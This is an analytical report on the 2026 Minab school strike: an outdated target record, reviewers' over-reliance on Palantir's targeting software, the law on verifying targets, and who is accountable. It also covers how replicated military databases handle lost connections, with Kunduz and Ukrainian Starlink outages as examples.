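Showing the source and age of each piece of information is a sensible starting point, because a reviewer can't question a date the screen doesn't show. The experimental evidence for this is indirect. More detail removed the Israeli participants' preference for human advice, and the abstract of *Black Box Warfare* adds that explanations encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), an experiment on interface design, showing the AI's confidence made people more likely to follow it when it was right and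 less likely when it was wrong. Having the AI ask the user questions also helped. Confidence scores help only if they are well calibrated.

*From Text to Trust* (2025) found that showing people a language model's written analysis alongside an AI recommendation did not significantly change their accuracy or their reliance on the AI, whether the analysis appeared all at once or in steps. Showing "function last confirmed in 2011" beside the approval button on a targeting screen would therefore probably help reviewers more than adding three paragraphs about the building.

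Reviewers can disregard even a clear warning. Before the strike on the school in Minab, commanders reportedly set aside alerts about old records. If so, they accepted the system's proposed targets but rejected its sound warnings to check them, and wanting to move quickly could explain both choices. Training people simply to distrust machines would make them more likely to reject sound warnings.

Requiring an independent source can catch errors that reviewers cannot see in a shared file. In the example with three careful reviewers, 7.5 wrong targets got through on average because their files contained no sign of the mistake. If a separate source exposed 80 per cent of those, only 1.5 would remain. The source has to be separate, because a copy of the same information would expose none of them. This remedy has the clearest logic, but it is slow. At half an hour per target, 1,000 checks take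 500 hours, more than twice the time the 20 reviewers have in a day. A commander could require the check first for buildings near homes, old records and targets whose files rely on a single source.

Planting known errors in training would let reviewers practise finding rare mistakes and let the army measure how many they miss. There appears to be no published trial of this method with targeting staff, so its benefit is uncertain. A good test would also include unusual but correct targets, because a reviewer could otherwise score perfectly by rejecting everything strange. With 200 planted errors, a measured catch rate of 80 per cent would have a margin of about 5.5 percentage points either way. The errors should vary so that staff don't just learn to recognise one kind. They belong in a separate training copy of the database, since a false target planted in the live version could end up on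 a strike list.

The evidence for training on a system's limits is mixed. The West Point results are consistent with a benefit, but they don't isolate the effect of any course. Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a little familiarity followed AI advice more often than people with none, so a one-hour introduction could raise confidence faster than judgement. But among people who had done poorly in practice, the share of good decisions about whether to accept AI advice rose with knowledge of AI, from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent. This compares people who already differed, so it doesn't show that teaching those who knew less would have produced the same improvement.

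CSET, the Georgetown University centre that also published Probasco's study, recommends that armies share performance data, document system flaws and user mistakes, and appoint officers in each unit to report them. No trial has tested these measures either, but they would provide material for better training. A course could show analysts real cases in which their own software failed in snow, relied on an old record or mistook a decoy for a launcher. It could then test them on new cases in which the software's advice is sometimes wrong, under the deadlines they face at work.

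## The Minab school strike and the duty to verify a target

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, US Tomahawk cruise missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times in September, reports that the missiles killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The American record for the building still classified it as part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces.

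The Pentagon has not published its own investigation, so most of what the public knows about the American side comes from anonymous officials. They agree that the record was out of date, but their accounts seem to differ on whether anyone received a warning about it.

### From naval base to school

The record was probably right when it was first written. In 2013 the school building and the base stood in one compound, according to satellite images that Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore examined for CNN in *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. In its own review of the imagery, The New York Times (2026) also found that the watchtowers near the building had gone and that the school had three public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls.

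Bloomberg reports that the building work ended in 2017 and that a 2018 image shows a football pitch and play markings. Another image, from December 2025, about two months before the attack, shows dozens of people in the courtyard, apparently playing. *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike published by Just Security, notes that the school had also been online for years. Officials told the *Times* that they did not know exactly when the school had opened, but the record must have been wrong for at least seven years.

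In 2019 an American analyst noticed that the site had changed and logged remarks about it in a system that, according to Bloomberg's sources, was not connected to the authoritative database. CNN's sources also described a finding that stayed in a separate tool and never reached the database, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The two news organisations may have spoken to some of the same people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

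It also isn't clear what the analyst wrote. A note about a new wall and entrance should have led somebody to recheck the building, while a note that it was now a school should have taken it off any target list.

Democratic Senator Kaine (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that after the analyst raised concerns, the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". If he meant that staff kept confirming the building's function, the record should have had a recent date and triggered no age warning. He may have meant only that the school stayed on approved target lists, which can happen without anyone rechecking the intelligence. He also asked what procedure analysts have for reporting doubts about a target and what happens to the target once they do.

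### From the database to the strike list

People briefed on the preliminary findings told The New York Times that the DIA had given Central Command a "target coding" that labelled the school as a military target. Officers at Central Command then used the old data to create coordinates for the strike. In March, investigators did not yet know how the data had reached those officers or whether the DIA had newer data.

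When DIA data is old, intelligence officers are supposed to update it with imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, and Central Command is supposed to check what it receives. The *Times* adds that Iran's navy had long been a lower priority for the DIA than Iran's missiles, China or North Korea. That could explain why the record was old, but not why nobody rechecked it after the navy became a main target of the war.

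As the attack approached, the Pentagon wanted strikes that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and the IRGC's naval arm was high on Central Command's list. According to the Los Angeles Times, staff fed the Minab record into MSS with other potential targets, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. It is unclear whether an algorithm ranked it or staff picked it with the software's help. Much of the work of preparing a list of proposed targets, which had taken hours in earlier conflicts, now took several minutes.

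Senior Pentagon leaders also kept pressing lower-ranking officers for targets in the last days before the war and for weeks afterwards, according to Xinhua, China's state news agency, in a summary of CNN's reporting. Analysts spent their limited time on missile launchers and aircraft, and the record of the base in Minab was passed on without being revised.

The target then passed through several stages of review, which traditionally involve intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. No public account identifies anyone who compared the record with a recent picture, or the officer who gave final approval.

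### The attack

According to Just Security, the missiles struck between about 10:00 and 10:45 local time, while 170 to 264 pupils were present. Mehr, a semi-official Iranian news agency, puts the attack at about 11:15. Bloomberg counts two missiles, while Just Security counts three.

The number of missiles and the time between them matter because a pause would have given commanders a chance to stop. According to Just Security, after the first missile hit, the principal moved pupils to a prayer room and called their parents, and the second missile hit that room. If the Americans could see what the first missile had hit, they should have reconsidered firing the others. If they had programmed all the missiles in advance and fired them together, they had no chance to reconsider between strikes, though planners could have asked beforehand whether they needed several.

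Death tolls range from about 150 to 182. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died. Mehr reported a breakdown from Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman who introduced articles of impeachment against Hegseth: at least 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents who had tried to get their children out, a school bus driver, a pharmacy technician from a nearby clinic, and a teacher's unborn child. The parents' deaths are consistent with a pause between explosions, but the United States was also striking the base next door, so some parents may have set out before anything hit the school.

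Officials told Bloomberg that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible. President Trump at first blamed Iran, which has no Tomahawks.

### Can both accounts of the warnings be true?

In July 2026 three sources told CNN that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was badly out of date. Two of them said commanders did this for "expediency", as staff rushed to supply targets, and that the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school (Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). Bloomberg's sources, who worked on the internal investigation, said that some Central Command staff had relied too much on the AI in MSS and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Bloomberg could not establish why they expected this.

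In one account, commanders overrode warnings, while in the other, staff were waiting for warnings that apparently never came. Both could be true if the staff weren't looking where the warnings appeared. Xinhua's summary places the warnings in the two intelligence databases, MIDB and MARS. If MSS took in the Minab record without its warning, staff working in MSS would have seen an ordinary entry, and those who believed the software checked for old data would have found the missing warning reassuring. Senior officers could meanwhile have known that many records were overdue for review and decided to go ahead.

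The order of events could also explain the difference. Adding a flagged site to the strike list required a senior officer's approval, according to another summary of CNN's report by Actualno, a Bulgarian news site. This requirement comes from a translated summary, so it needs caution. If an officer approved old records in a batch, the people who handled the Minab target afterwards may have seen only that it was approved. If the summary is right, the American system already had something like the block on expired records proposed earlier, and senior officers let the records through anyway.

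The two groups may also have meant different kinds of warning. An age warning appears when nobody has checked a record for a set period, and before this war hundreds of fixed sites may have had one. A contradiction warning would appear when new evidence conflicts with a record, such as a picture of a playground at a "naval facility". Staff who had seen hundreds of age warnings might still have expected MSS to flag the few records that were wrong.

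On present evidence the accounts are compatible. The warnings were probably in the databases, with at least some MSS users unable to see them. The accounts would conflict if MSS had clearly displayed the warning to the same people who said they were waiting for one. This is possible, since Aydogan's summary places the alerts in the Pentagon's "target-development platform", which could mean MSS. The sources may also want to shift blame, with database maintainers blaming commanders for ignoring warnings and commanders blaming their staff for trusting the software too much. The Pentagon could settle the matter with a copy of the Minab entry as each reviewer saw it.

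### Palantir's reply and the checks added later

A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". The spokesperson also said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Two people familiar with Palantir's Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data, but added that users of such tools often come to expect things that aren't in the contract.

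No public evidence shows that MSS malfunctioned. In March, officials told The New York Times that investigators had looked at AI models and data-processing programs and thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. The newspaper added that Claude, the language model that works with MSS, does not directly create targets. The officials' view is consistent with the later finding that staff relied too much on AI, because software can work as designed and still pass on an old label that users then trust too much.

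"No fault" can therefore mean that the program worked as specified, though the specification itself may have been incomplete. A screen can work as designed and still make an old record hard to notice if it shows a building's supposed function without the date of the last check. It is also easier to say that there is no evidence of a fault while most of the evidence is secret.

A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that after the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for facts that would rule it out, and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The functions had already caught some anomalies, but the source did not say how many, how many were false alarms, or whether the functions would have flagged the Minab record.

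The Pentagon could test that last point by running the checks on the Minab file as it stood on 27 February, mixed with a few hundred other old files that analysts have since verified by hand. A useful check should flag the school and most of the other wrong records without flagging nearly every correct one. It would need access to recent imagery, public maps and the tool that held the analyst's remark, because a program can't find a contradiction if all its sources repeat the same old entry.

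Adding the functions later suggests that they were technically possible and that either Palantir or its customer could have thought of them earlier. The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade had already shown that an unchecked address could lead to a strike on the wrong building. Adding them later doesn't prove, however, that Palantir had a duty to provide them before the war.

### The missing civilian-protection review

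After an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021, the Biden administration built up a staff to reduce civilian harm. They mapped where civilians lived and worked, estimated how many might be near a target, and suggested less dangerous ways to attack it. Straight Arrow News, citing ProPublica, reported that about 200 people once did this work, including about 30 at the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence.

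Under Hegseth the Pentagon cut these teams by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, though the command later refilled a few posts. Bloomberg's sources said no one on the team reviewed the Minab site before the strike. They blamed both the cuts and a separate decision to leave the team out of planning and operations. Such reviews had become routine, though they were not mandatory.

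The cuts probably mattered a good deal for a list of this size. Ten people working four 50-hour weeks have 2,000 hours, or two hours for each of 1,000 targets. One person has 12 minutes for each. A reviewer with two hours could look at several years of imagery and search for the site on the internet, while one with 12 minutes might only reread the file.

It is less certain that a full team would have saved the school. Bloomberg says it is unclear whether such a review would have raised questions about the site. The staff might have concentrated on targets in crowded city districts, and commanders willing to bypass warnings about old data might have overruled the staff too. But unlike the lawyers and weapons specialists, these reviewers would have had a specific reason to ask who used the building. In October 2026 Central Command held a symposium on reducing civilian harm, and a spokesman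 said it regularly convened experts on the subject.

### What the law requires

The main rule is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that its targets are not civilian, and must take constant care to spare civilians throughout the operation. Under Article 52, if there is doubt about whether a school or other place normally used by civilians is serving a military purpose, attackers must presume that it is not. The United States has not joined the treaty, but Just Security treats these rules as customary law, which also binds states outside the treaty.

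"Feasible" depends on the time, staff and information available. A crew that sees a launcher about to fire can't wait a day for another picture, but the base in Minab was a fixed site that the Americans had known about for years, and they chose the day of the attack. If an analyst needed ten minutes to compare a site with a recent image, checking 1,000 sites would take about 167 hours, which 17 analysts could cover in one ten-hour day. The New York Times reports that the DIA and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at the military's combatant commands. Those analysts had other urgent work, and some sites would have needed more than ten minutes, but a basic check still seems to have been feasible.

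A basic check would also have been more likely to catch the error here than in Belgrade, where nothing visible from above marked the building as an embassy. At Minab, an analyst could have seen the fence, the entrances and the sports field.

One wrong entry in the function field could defeat several later safeguards. A lawyer who reads "naval facility" will conclude that the building is a lawful target. The specialist who estimates civilian harm may assume that few civilians are inside, so the attack will also appear proportionate, meaning that the expected civilian harm is not excessive compared with the expected military gain. Both may do their work correctly and still approve an attack on a school. *When Intelligence Fails* makes this point about the legal review and concludes that the failure was systemic.

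In the American view, a commander who attacks a civilian building has not broken the law if he reasonably and in good faith believed it was military. The dispute is therefore mostly about what counts as reasonable. Just Security argues that failing to check the building was itself a breach, separate from the mistake about what it was. Human Rights Watch's *Middle East conflict attacks on civilians and harms to children must end* (2026), a statement to the UN Human Rights Council, took a similar view of the precautions and called for a war crimes investigation.

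### The UN mission's finding of recklessness

In September 2026 the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, which the Human Rights Council established in 2022, found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime at Minab by launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission found that the school was clearly identifiable and saw no evidence of military use. At least 156 people died there, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026).

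Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission also concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact. That rules out a stray missile or damage from an explosion at the base, but it doesn't mean that the Americans knew they were attacking a school, since officers who believed an old record would have aimed at the same spot.

Whether the strike was a war crime depends on what those responsible knew about the risk. The UN mission considered that failing to update the databases and confirm the target went beyond negligence, because the United States was "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and acted recklessly, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *UN mission cites possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. Just Security, writing when only preliminary findings were known, thought a war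 crime would be hard to prove. The Rome Statute, which established the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge, and nobody in the targeting chain appeared to have known that the building was a school.

The disagreement is partly about the legal test. In its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that "wilfully" attacking civilians can include doing so recklessly. Under such a test, awareness of a serious risk may be enough.

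Just Security noted that a commander's criminal responsibility would look different if somebody had specifically warned him about the mistake. CNN's later reports of warnings strengthen the case against commanders, though a warning that a record is old is not a specific warning about a school. If a commander approves 200 targets with expired records, and one in 20 such records is wrong, he should expect about ten errors without knowing which records contain them. Approving all 200 without a check looks reckless, even though he doesn't intend to hit any particular civilian building.

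The American government rejected the findings. The Pentagon declined to comment on an outside organisation's report and said its own investigation was continuing. White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict, and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. None of the three said whether anyone had checked the building. In the same report, the UN mission accuses Iran's government of crimes against humanity in its suppression of protests, which makes it harder to dismiss the mission as an ally of Tehran. The mission also blames the United States for a strike that killed 22 people in Lamerd on the same day as the Minab strike, but Central Command denies carrying it out.

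The mission can't put anyone on trial, but national or international courts could use its evidence. It urged both countries to compensate victims and keep the violations from happening again, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026).

### Who answers for a shared record

At least four parties handled the Minab record or the software that displayed it, and each can point to a failure by another.

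| Party | Its part | What may have gone wrong | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producer: the DIA | Classified the building and supplied the data | It passed on a function that was years out of date | Whether it held newer information |
| Supplier: Palantir | Built MSS, which brought the data together | Users expected a check that the company says it did not owe them | What training and sales material led them to expect |
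| User: Central Command's targeting staff | Turned the record into coordinates and a target file | They did not check the building's current use | Which warnings they saw and how much time they had |
| Approving commander | Put the target on the strike list | On CNN's account, senior commanders bypassed the age warnings | Who decided, and for how many targets at once |

The legal duty to verify falls on those who plan or decide on an attack, so it rests mainly with Central Command. Its officers may rely on the DIA's work if that is reasonable, but a warning that the work is out of date makes this much less reasonable. A contract cannot transfer the duty to Palantir. The company would bear more responsibility if it had falsely told users that MSS checked the age of records, but there is no public evidence that it told them this.

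Dereliction of duty, under Article 92 of the US Uniform Code of Military Justice, may be a more realistic charge than a war crime. Prosecutors would have to show that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it. They would not have to prove intent to hit a school. But the article applies only to people in uniform, which excludes civilian analysts and company staff, and prosecutors would have to identify a particular person to charge.

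Shared records make that person hard to find. Many officers would have been responsible for verifying the data, according to The New York Times. If each reasonably relied on another to check the building, an investigation may find a serious failure but no clear offender. A commander could reduce this problem before a war by requiring one named officer to sign for each target's current function, with the date and the source used. That officer would need enough time to do the check, or the signature would mainly identify someone to blame.

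The DIA, as the producer, would still be responsible for its records. If the duty to verify begins only when a commander picks a target, it comes too late to correct thousands of neglected records, as the rush before this war showed. The DIA is better placed than a headquarters at war to correct them over several years, and it should be accountable when analysts' remarks never reach the authoritative database.

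### Too much integration or too little

Critics of shared targeting systems can fairly point to Minab. MSS combined more than 150 data inputs, cut hours of staff work to minutes, and presented an old classification to people who relied on it too much. Just Security warns that such a system may make an old mistake look like confident analysis. The order to prepare a huge opening attack might have met more resistance if staff had still needed hours for each list.

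The history of the record supports the opposite reading, that the systems shared too little data. An analyst noticed the change in 2019, nearly seven years before the war, when there was no rush, but the remark stayed in a tool that was not linked to the authoritative database. Public evidence of the school apparently never reached that database either. If age warnings existed in MIDB and MARS but not in MSS, that was another missing connection. Separate systems and slower work do not guarantee safety. In 1999, three review meetings and several databases failed to prevent the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

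American forces had connected the steps that lead to a strike more fully than the sources whose information could have stopped one. Too little integration better explains why the record stayed wrong for so long, while speed and over-reliance better explain why nobody caught the error in the last days before the strike.

More links alone might not have been enough. If the analyst's remark had appeared in the database as just another comment, commanders in a hurry could have ignored it along with the age warnings. A better design would suspend the target when an analyst reports a possible change of use, and keep it suspended until someone resolves the report with a recent image or another independent source. This would sometimes delay attacks on real military sites, because analysts raise false alarms. A day's delay usually matters much less for a fixed building beside a public street than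 for a missile launcher.

### The report that Congress has not seen

Within a week, the military had completed the first two stages of its damage assessment, which indicated American responsibility. In March it opened a formal investigation that was to include interviews with planners, commanders and those who carried out the strike, according to Michigan Public (2026). A general from outside Central Command led the investigation and submitted his findings in April. Central Command has held the report since then.

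The DIA would normally also carry out a third stage, a full review of the imagery and other intelligence, but by early July nobody had ordered one. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for such a prominent strike and said the Pentagon was in "damage control". A US official said instead that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage, and that the delay came from failures going back years, with several layers of possible mistakes.

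Central Command also restricted the interviews to a handful of officers while American forces were still striking Iran, so other users of the same databases could not learn from the interviews which checks had failed. Palantir's added functions and other changes to the databases may have fixed part of the problem, but outsiders can't compare these changes with the investigation's findings.

Pressure from Congress has grown steadily. Lawmakers publicly demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), and Kaine asked for answers by 14 August. On 8 October more than 70 Democrats wrote to Hegseth about civilian casualties in Iran. Later that month officials said privately that the Pentagon intended to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest (The Straits Times, *Pentagon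 plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). By 22 November, after the elections, the government had still not named the causes of the strike, according to a Russian-language report by 72news.ru that cited *The Atlantic*.

Both houses have tried to use the annual defence policy bill to make the Pentagon hand over its findings. The House committee's version would require the Pentagon to give the committee its final report within 30 days of completion, and the Senate's draft would also compel the release of this and other investigations into civilian harm. Negotiators were still working on a joint text in mid-October. The House wording is weak because the 30 days would start only once the investigation was complete. Officials told Bloomberg that it had been all but complete for months, while the Pentagon still described it as ongoing.

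## What happens when command centres lose contact and their copies differ

The record of the school in Minab stayed wrong for years even though the networks were working. When a connection breaks, a record can become wrong at one headquarters within minutes while every other headquarters has the right version. Two headquarters can also make incompatible changes during the break, for example by each ordering a strike on the same launcher. Engineers can rule out both kinds of error only by making the database refuse some requests until the connection returns.

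### How a change reaches the other sites

Suppose Central Command, an army corps and an allied headquarters each hold a copy of the same database. An officer at Central Command learns that aid workers have opened a clinic in a warehouse, and marks the building as protected. In a common form of replication, four things then happen:

1. Central Command's server saves the change and gives it the next number in a log, say 4,182.
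2. The server sends the numbered change to the corps and the ally.
3. Their servers apply the changes in order and send back an acknowledgement.
4. If no acknowledgement arrives, Central Command's server sends the change again.

The replication delay is the time between the first step and when another site applies the change. It can be a fraction of a second on a good line, but if the line breaks, it can last as long as the outage. Here the corps loses its connection at 09:58, two minutes before the officer protects the warehouse.

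| Time | Central Command's copy | The corps' copy |
|---|---|---|
| 09:58 | Valid target | Valid target (connection lost) |
| 10:00 | Protected: clinic | Valid target |
| 10:05 | Protected: clinic | Valid target (a corps officer opens the record) |
| 10:20 | Protected: clinic | Protected: clinic (connection back, change 4,182 arrives) |

At 10:05 the corps' software can show the wrong status, "valid target", from its own copy. Or it can withhold the status until it has checked with Central Command, which leaves the officer waiting until 10:20. He would wait just as long for a building whose record nobody had changed.

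The old copy is usually right. If people change 500 of 100,000 records a day, about 2.4 of them change in the seven minutes between 09:58 and 10:05, so a record picked at random has roughly a 1 in 41,000 chance of being out of date. The risk is higher for a record somebody is about to act on, because the fighting that makes a building a target also brings in new reports about it. So a commander who has relied on the local copy through 50 short outages without trouble has learned little about the danger.

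### The CAP theorem

The corps' dilemma is an example of the CAP theorem, which the computer scientist Eric Brewer proposed in 2000. Its three letters stand for properties that Gilbert and Lynch, in *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem*, define for a simple service that stores and returns a value:

- Consistency means that the service behaves as if one central server handled every request, one at a time. A reader always gets the latest completed change.
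- Availability means that every request eventually gets a response.
- Partition tolerance means that the service has to cope with a network that may lose messages and split into groups of servers that can't reach one another.

According to the theorem, if the network can fail in this way, no service can guarantee both consistency and a response to every request. The proof is that the corps' server holds the same data at 10:05 whether or not somebody marked the warehouse as protected at 10:00, because any message about the change is lost. Waiting doesn't help while the break lasts, so the server can either respond and risk being wrong or not respond at all.

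Gilbert and Lynch add that a very slow message causes the same problem as a lost one. If the corps' server times out after ten seconds and uses its own copy, it may return an old status even though the link works and the change is on its way. Designers therefore can't promise that users will see old data only when the network is cut.

Nobody can choose a network that never breaks, so the common summary of the theorem as "pick two of three" is misleading. Kleppmann (2015), in *A Critique of the CAP Theorem*, also objects that the theorem's definition of availability has no time limit, so a response that takes a week still counts. He suggests measuring the share of requests that succeed within a set time, such as half a second. This measure suits a headquarters better, because a correct status is useless if it arrives after the launcher has left.

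Even when nothing is broken, a database that must return the latest value responds slowly over long distances, as *Approaches to Conflict-free Replicated Data Types* (2023) points out. *Quantifying and Generalizing the CAP Theorem* (2021) relates inconsistency, unavailability and network delay numerically. In a simplified example, if messages take 30 seconds to arrive and the software waits 10 seconds before it answers, the answer can miss changes made in the 20 seconds before the question. The software has to wait the full 30 seconds to miss none.

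A system can limit the damage by requiring agreement from a majority of sites instead of all of them. With five sites, three that can still reach one another can keep approving changes, while the other two have to stop. Kleppmann notes that users who can reach the majority don't notice how long the break lasts. In a war, though, the two sites cut off may be the headquarters closest to the fighting.

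Different parts of the database can also follow different rules, which Gilbert and Lynch describe as common in practice. A corps could keep viewing its local copy of the map but require a live connection to approve a strike on a fixed building. It would still need an exception for self-defence, since a unit under rocket fire can't wait for the connection to return.

### Two weapons for one launcher

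In the clinic example, one site changes a record and another reads it. The problem is harder when both sites make changes. Suppose the link between the corps and the ally fails at 11:00. At 11:02 the corps assigns a rocket to strike an enemy launcher that its screen shows as untargeted, and at 11:03 the ally assigns an aircraft to strike the same launcher. Both followed the rules, but one weapon is wasted and a second launcher may escape.

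Slow replication can cause such duplicates even when the link stays up. If two headquarters each pick a random moment in the same ten minutes to assign a weapon, and changes take five seconds to arrive, there is a 1.7 per cent chance that neither sees the other's choice in time. With a five-minute delay, the chance is 75 per cent.

A lock stops two headquarters from changing the same launcher's record at once. Before assigning a weapon, a headquarters asks an agreed server for permission to change the record, and the server grants it to one requester at a time. Gilbert and Lynch cite Google's Chubby, a lock service of this kind, as an example of a design that puts correct answers first and then responds as often as the network allows. They say this works well when all the servers are in one data centre. A corps that can't reach the lock server can't assign any weapons.

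Locks also need an expiry time, because otherwise a headquarters that loses its connection while holding one would block everyone else from attacking the target. But if the lock expires after ten minutes and the missile takes fifteen to arrive, an allied headquarters can take the lock and fire while the first missile is still in the air. The lock therefore has to last beyond the latest possible impact, but a longer lock may also delay an attack by anyone else if the first headquarters never fired.

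Version numbers remove the need to hold a lock. Both headquarters read version 7 of the record. The corps sends "assign rocket, if this is still version 7", and the main server accepts the change and creates version 8. The ally's request then arrives, also based on version 7, so the server rejects it and the ally has to read the record again. This is faster than locking when conflicts are rare, but both headquarters still need to reach the main server.

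If both sites accept changes while the link is down, a single version number isn't enough, because each site would produce a version 8. Engineers then keep a separate count of each site's changes. Suppose the record stands at corps 3, ally 5. The corps' change makes it 4 and 5, while the ally's makes it 3 and 6. Each version is higher on one count and lower on the other, which shows that each site made its change without having received the other's. The software can report the conflict when the link returns, but both weapons may have hit by then.

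Dividing the work in advance needs no connection. The corps could be allowed to strike anything west of a river, and the ally anything east of it. That prevents duplicate strikes as long as targets stay put, but it stops the ally's aircraft from attacking a launcher on the western bank even when the aircraft are much closer than any of the corps' rockets.

### Merging changes that conflict

When the sites reconnect, the software needs a rule for combining their versions. The simplest rule keeps the latest change. Suppose another site marked the building as a protected clinic at 10:00. At 10:04 the corps officer, whose copy still listed it as a warehouse, corrected the spelling of its name, and his software saved the whole record again, including "valid target". When the sites reconnect at 10:20, the rule keeps the corps' version because it is later, which removes the clinic's protection at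 every site. A clock that runs a few minutes fast can cause the same error by making an older change look newer.

Merging field by field would keep both the new spelling and the protection. If both sites changed the status field itself, the rule could be to keep the more protective value. Staff should apply that rule only when the version counts show a real conflict. Otherwise a laptop that has been offline for a month could restore the protection of a building that had since lawfully lost it.

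Some data merges without any such judgement. *Approaches to Conflict-free Replicated Data Types* surveys data structures whose copies can accept changes separately and still end up the same. A simple example is a list that sites can add to but not delete from, because the merged list keeps every entry. This would suit additions to a no-strike list. Any headquarters could add a building while offline, but would need a connection to remove one.

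However, copies that agree aren't necessarily correct. If two headquarters each assign a weapon to the same target while disconnected, the software can merge the assignments into a record that lists both weapons, but this doesn't prevent a duplicate strike. The software should alert both headquarters to such conflicts as soon as they reconnect, in case one can still call its aircraft back.

### Kunduz, 2015

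On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130U gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF). The crew had mistaken it for a Taliban-held building about 400 metres away. According to U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*, which describes the military's own investigation, MSF had given American officials the right coordinates and staff had entered them correctly in the no-strike database, but the crew didn't have ready access to it.

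The list could have reached the aircraft in at least three ways. Planners could have included it in the plan for the operation, but they left it out, and the plan was then loaded onto the aircraft's computers (The Washington Times (2016)). The crew could have loaded the list separately or heard about the hospital in a briefing, but they took off 69 minutes early to help troops in an emergency. When those troops turned out not to need the gunship, officials sent it on to Kunduz without the briefing (Spokane Public Radio (2015)). Finally, a ground commander e-mailed the list to the aircraft, but the satellite radio that carried text and images had failed. Only this third way depended on a connection. The investigators' report describes the list as "available but not considered".

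Even a working connection might not have prevented the strike. The radio failure interrupted exchanges with several headquarters, according to *'Fog of War' Led to Deadly Kunduz Hospital Strike* (2016), yet the crew still sent the hospital's coordinates to the American base at Bagram, presumably by another channel. Bagram had the current data and the right coordinates, but nobody there compared the coordinates with the no-strike list, The Washington Times (2015) reports.

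None of this explains why the crew aimed at the wrong building. Central Command's summary attributes the mistake to human errors made worse by failures of procedure and equipment, and mentions fatigue, poor communication and poor coordination. The hospital also roughly matched the description of the intended target and had no internationally recognised symbol that the crew could readily see at night. Government Executive's *US Blames Tech for Hospital Strike. But There’s More To The Story* (2016) adds that the crew became disoriented and ignored both a warning and rules of engagement.

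The list of protected sites would have helped only if somebody had checked it against the coordinates that the crew sent to Bagram, which would have matched the hospital. Checking the position of the Taliban-held building instead would have shown no protected site there, and might have reassured a crew convinced that it was aiming at that building.

Information also moved too slowly once the attack began. The gunship opened fire at about 2:08, and from about 2:19 several American officials heard that the hospital was under attack. The message passed through several levels of command before the firing stopped at about 2:38, 19 minutes after the first report. The investigation counted at least 30 deaths, and MSF later raised the number to 42.

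Afterwards the military decided to load no-strike coordinates onto aircraft before take-off. This deals with the failed radio and the missing briefing, but the crew's copy can go out of date during the flight.

### Lost satellite links in Ukraine

Ukrainian units often reach Delta through Starlink, so an outage can cut many of them off from the shared map at once. The table lists reported interruptions to Ukrainian forces' service. Starshield is the military version of Starlink.

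| When | What failed | How long | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24–25 July 2025 | Starlink along the entire front | About two and a half hours | Drones flew without live video |
| A later morning | Starlink along the entire front | 34 minutes until service began to return | Interrupted communications |
| February 2026 | Some terminals, during a new registration scheme | Mostly brief | Minor outages, and no service for unregistered private terminals |
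| 13–24 October 2026 | Links to fast-moving drones | About ten days | Units cancelled some missions |
| November 2026 | Starshield links above 161 km/h | At least five days | Interceptors failed to catch some jet-powered drones |

In July 2025 Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, reported the Starlink outage at 22:41 and the return of service by 01:05 (Forces News). SpaceX, the American company that runs Starlink, blamed internal software in its core network, according to Kohanets. Arab News' *Ukraine says Starlink’s global outage hit its military communications* (2025) reports that units kept flying without video and used strike drones for reconnaissance. At Delta's 2024 rate of 600,000 new objects a month, units would have added about 2,000 during the outage. Delta can work offline, so many of those sightings may have stayed on local devices, where neighbouring units could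 not see them. There appears to be no published count of outdated markers or duplicate strikes from that night.

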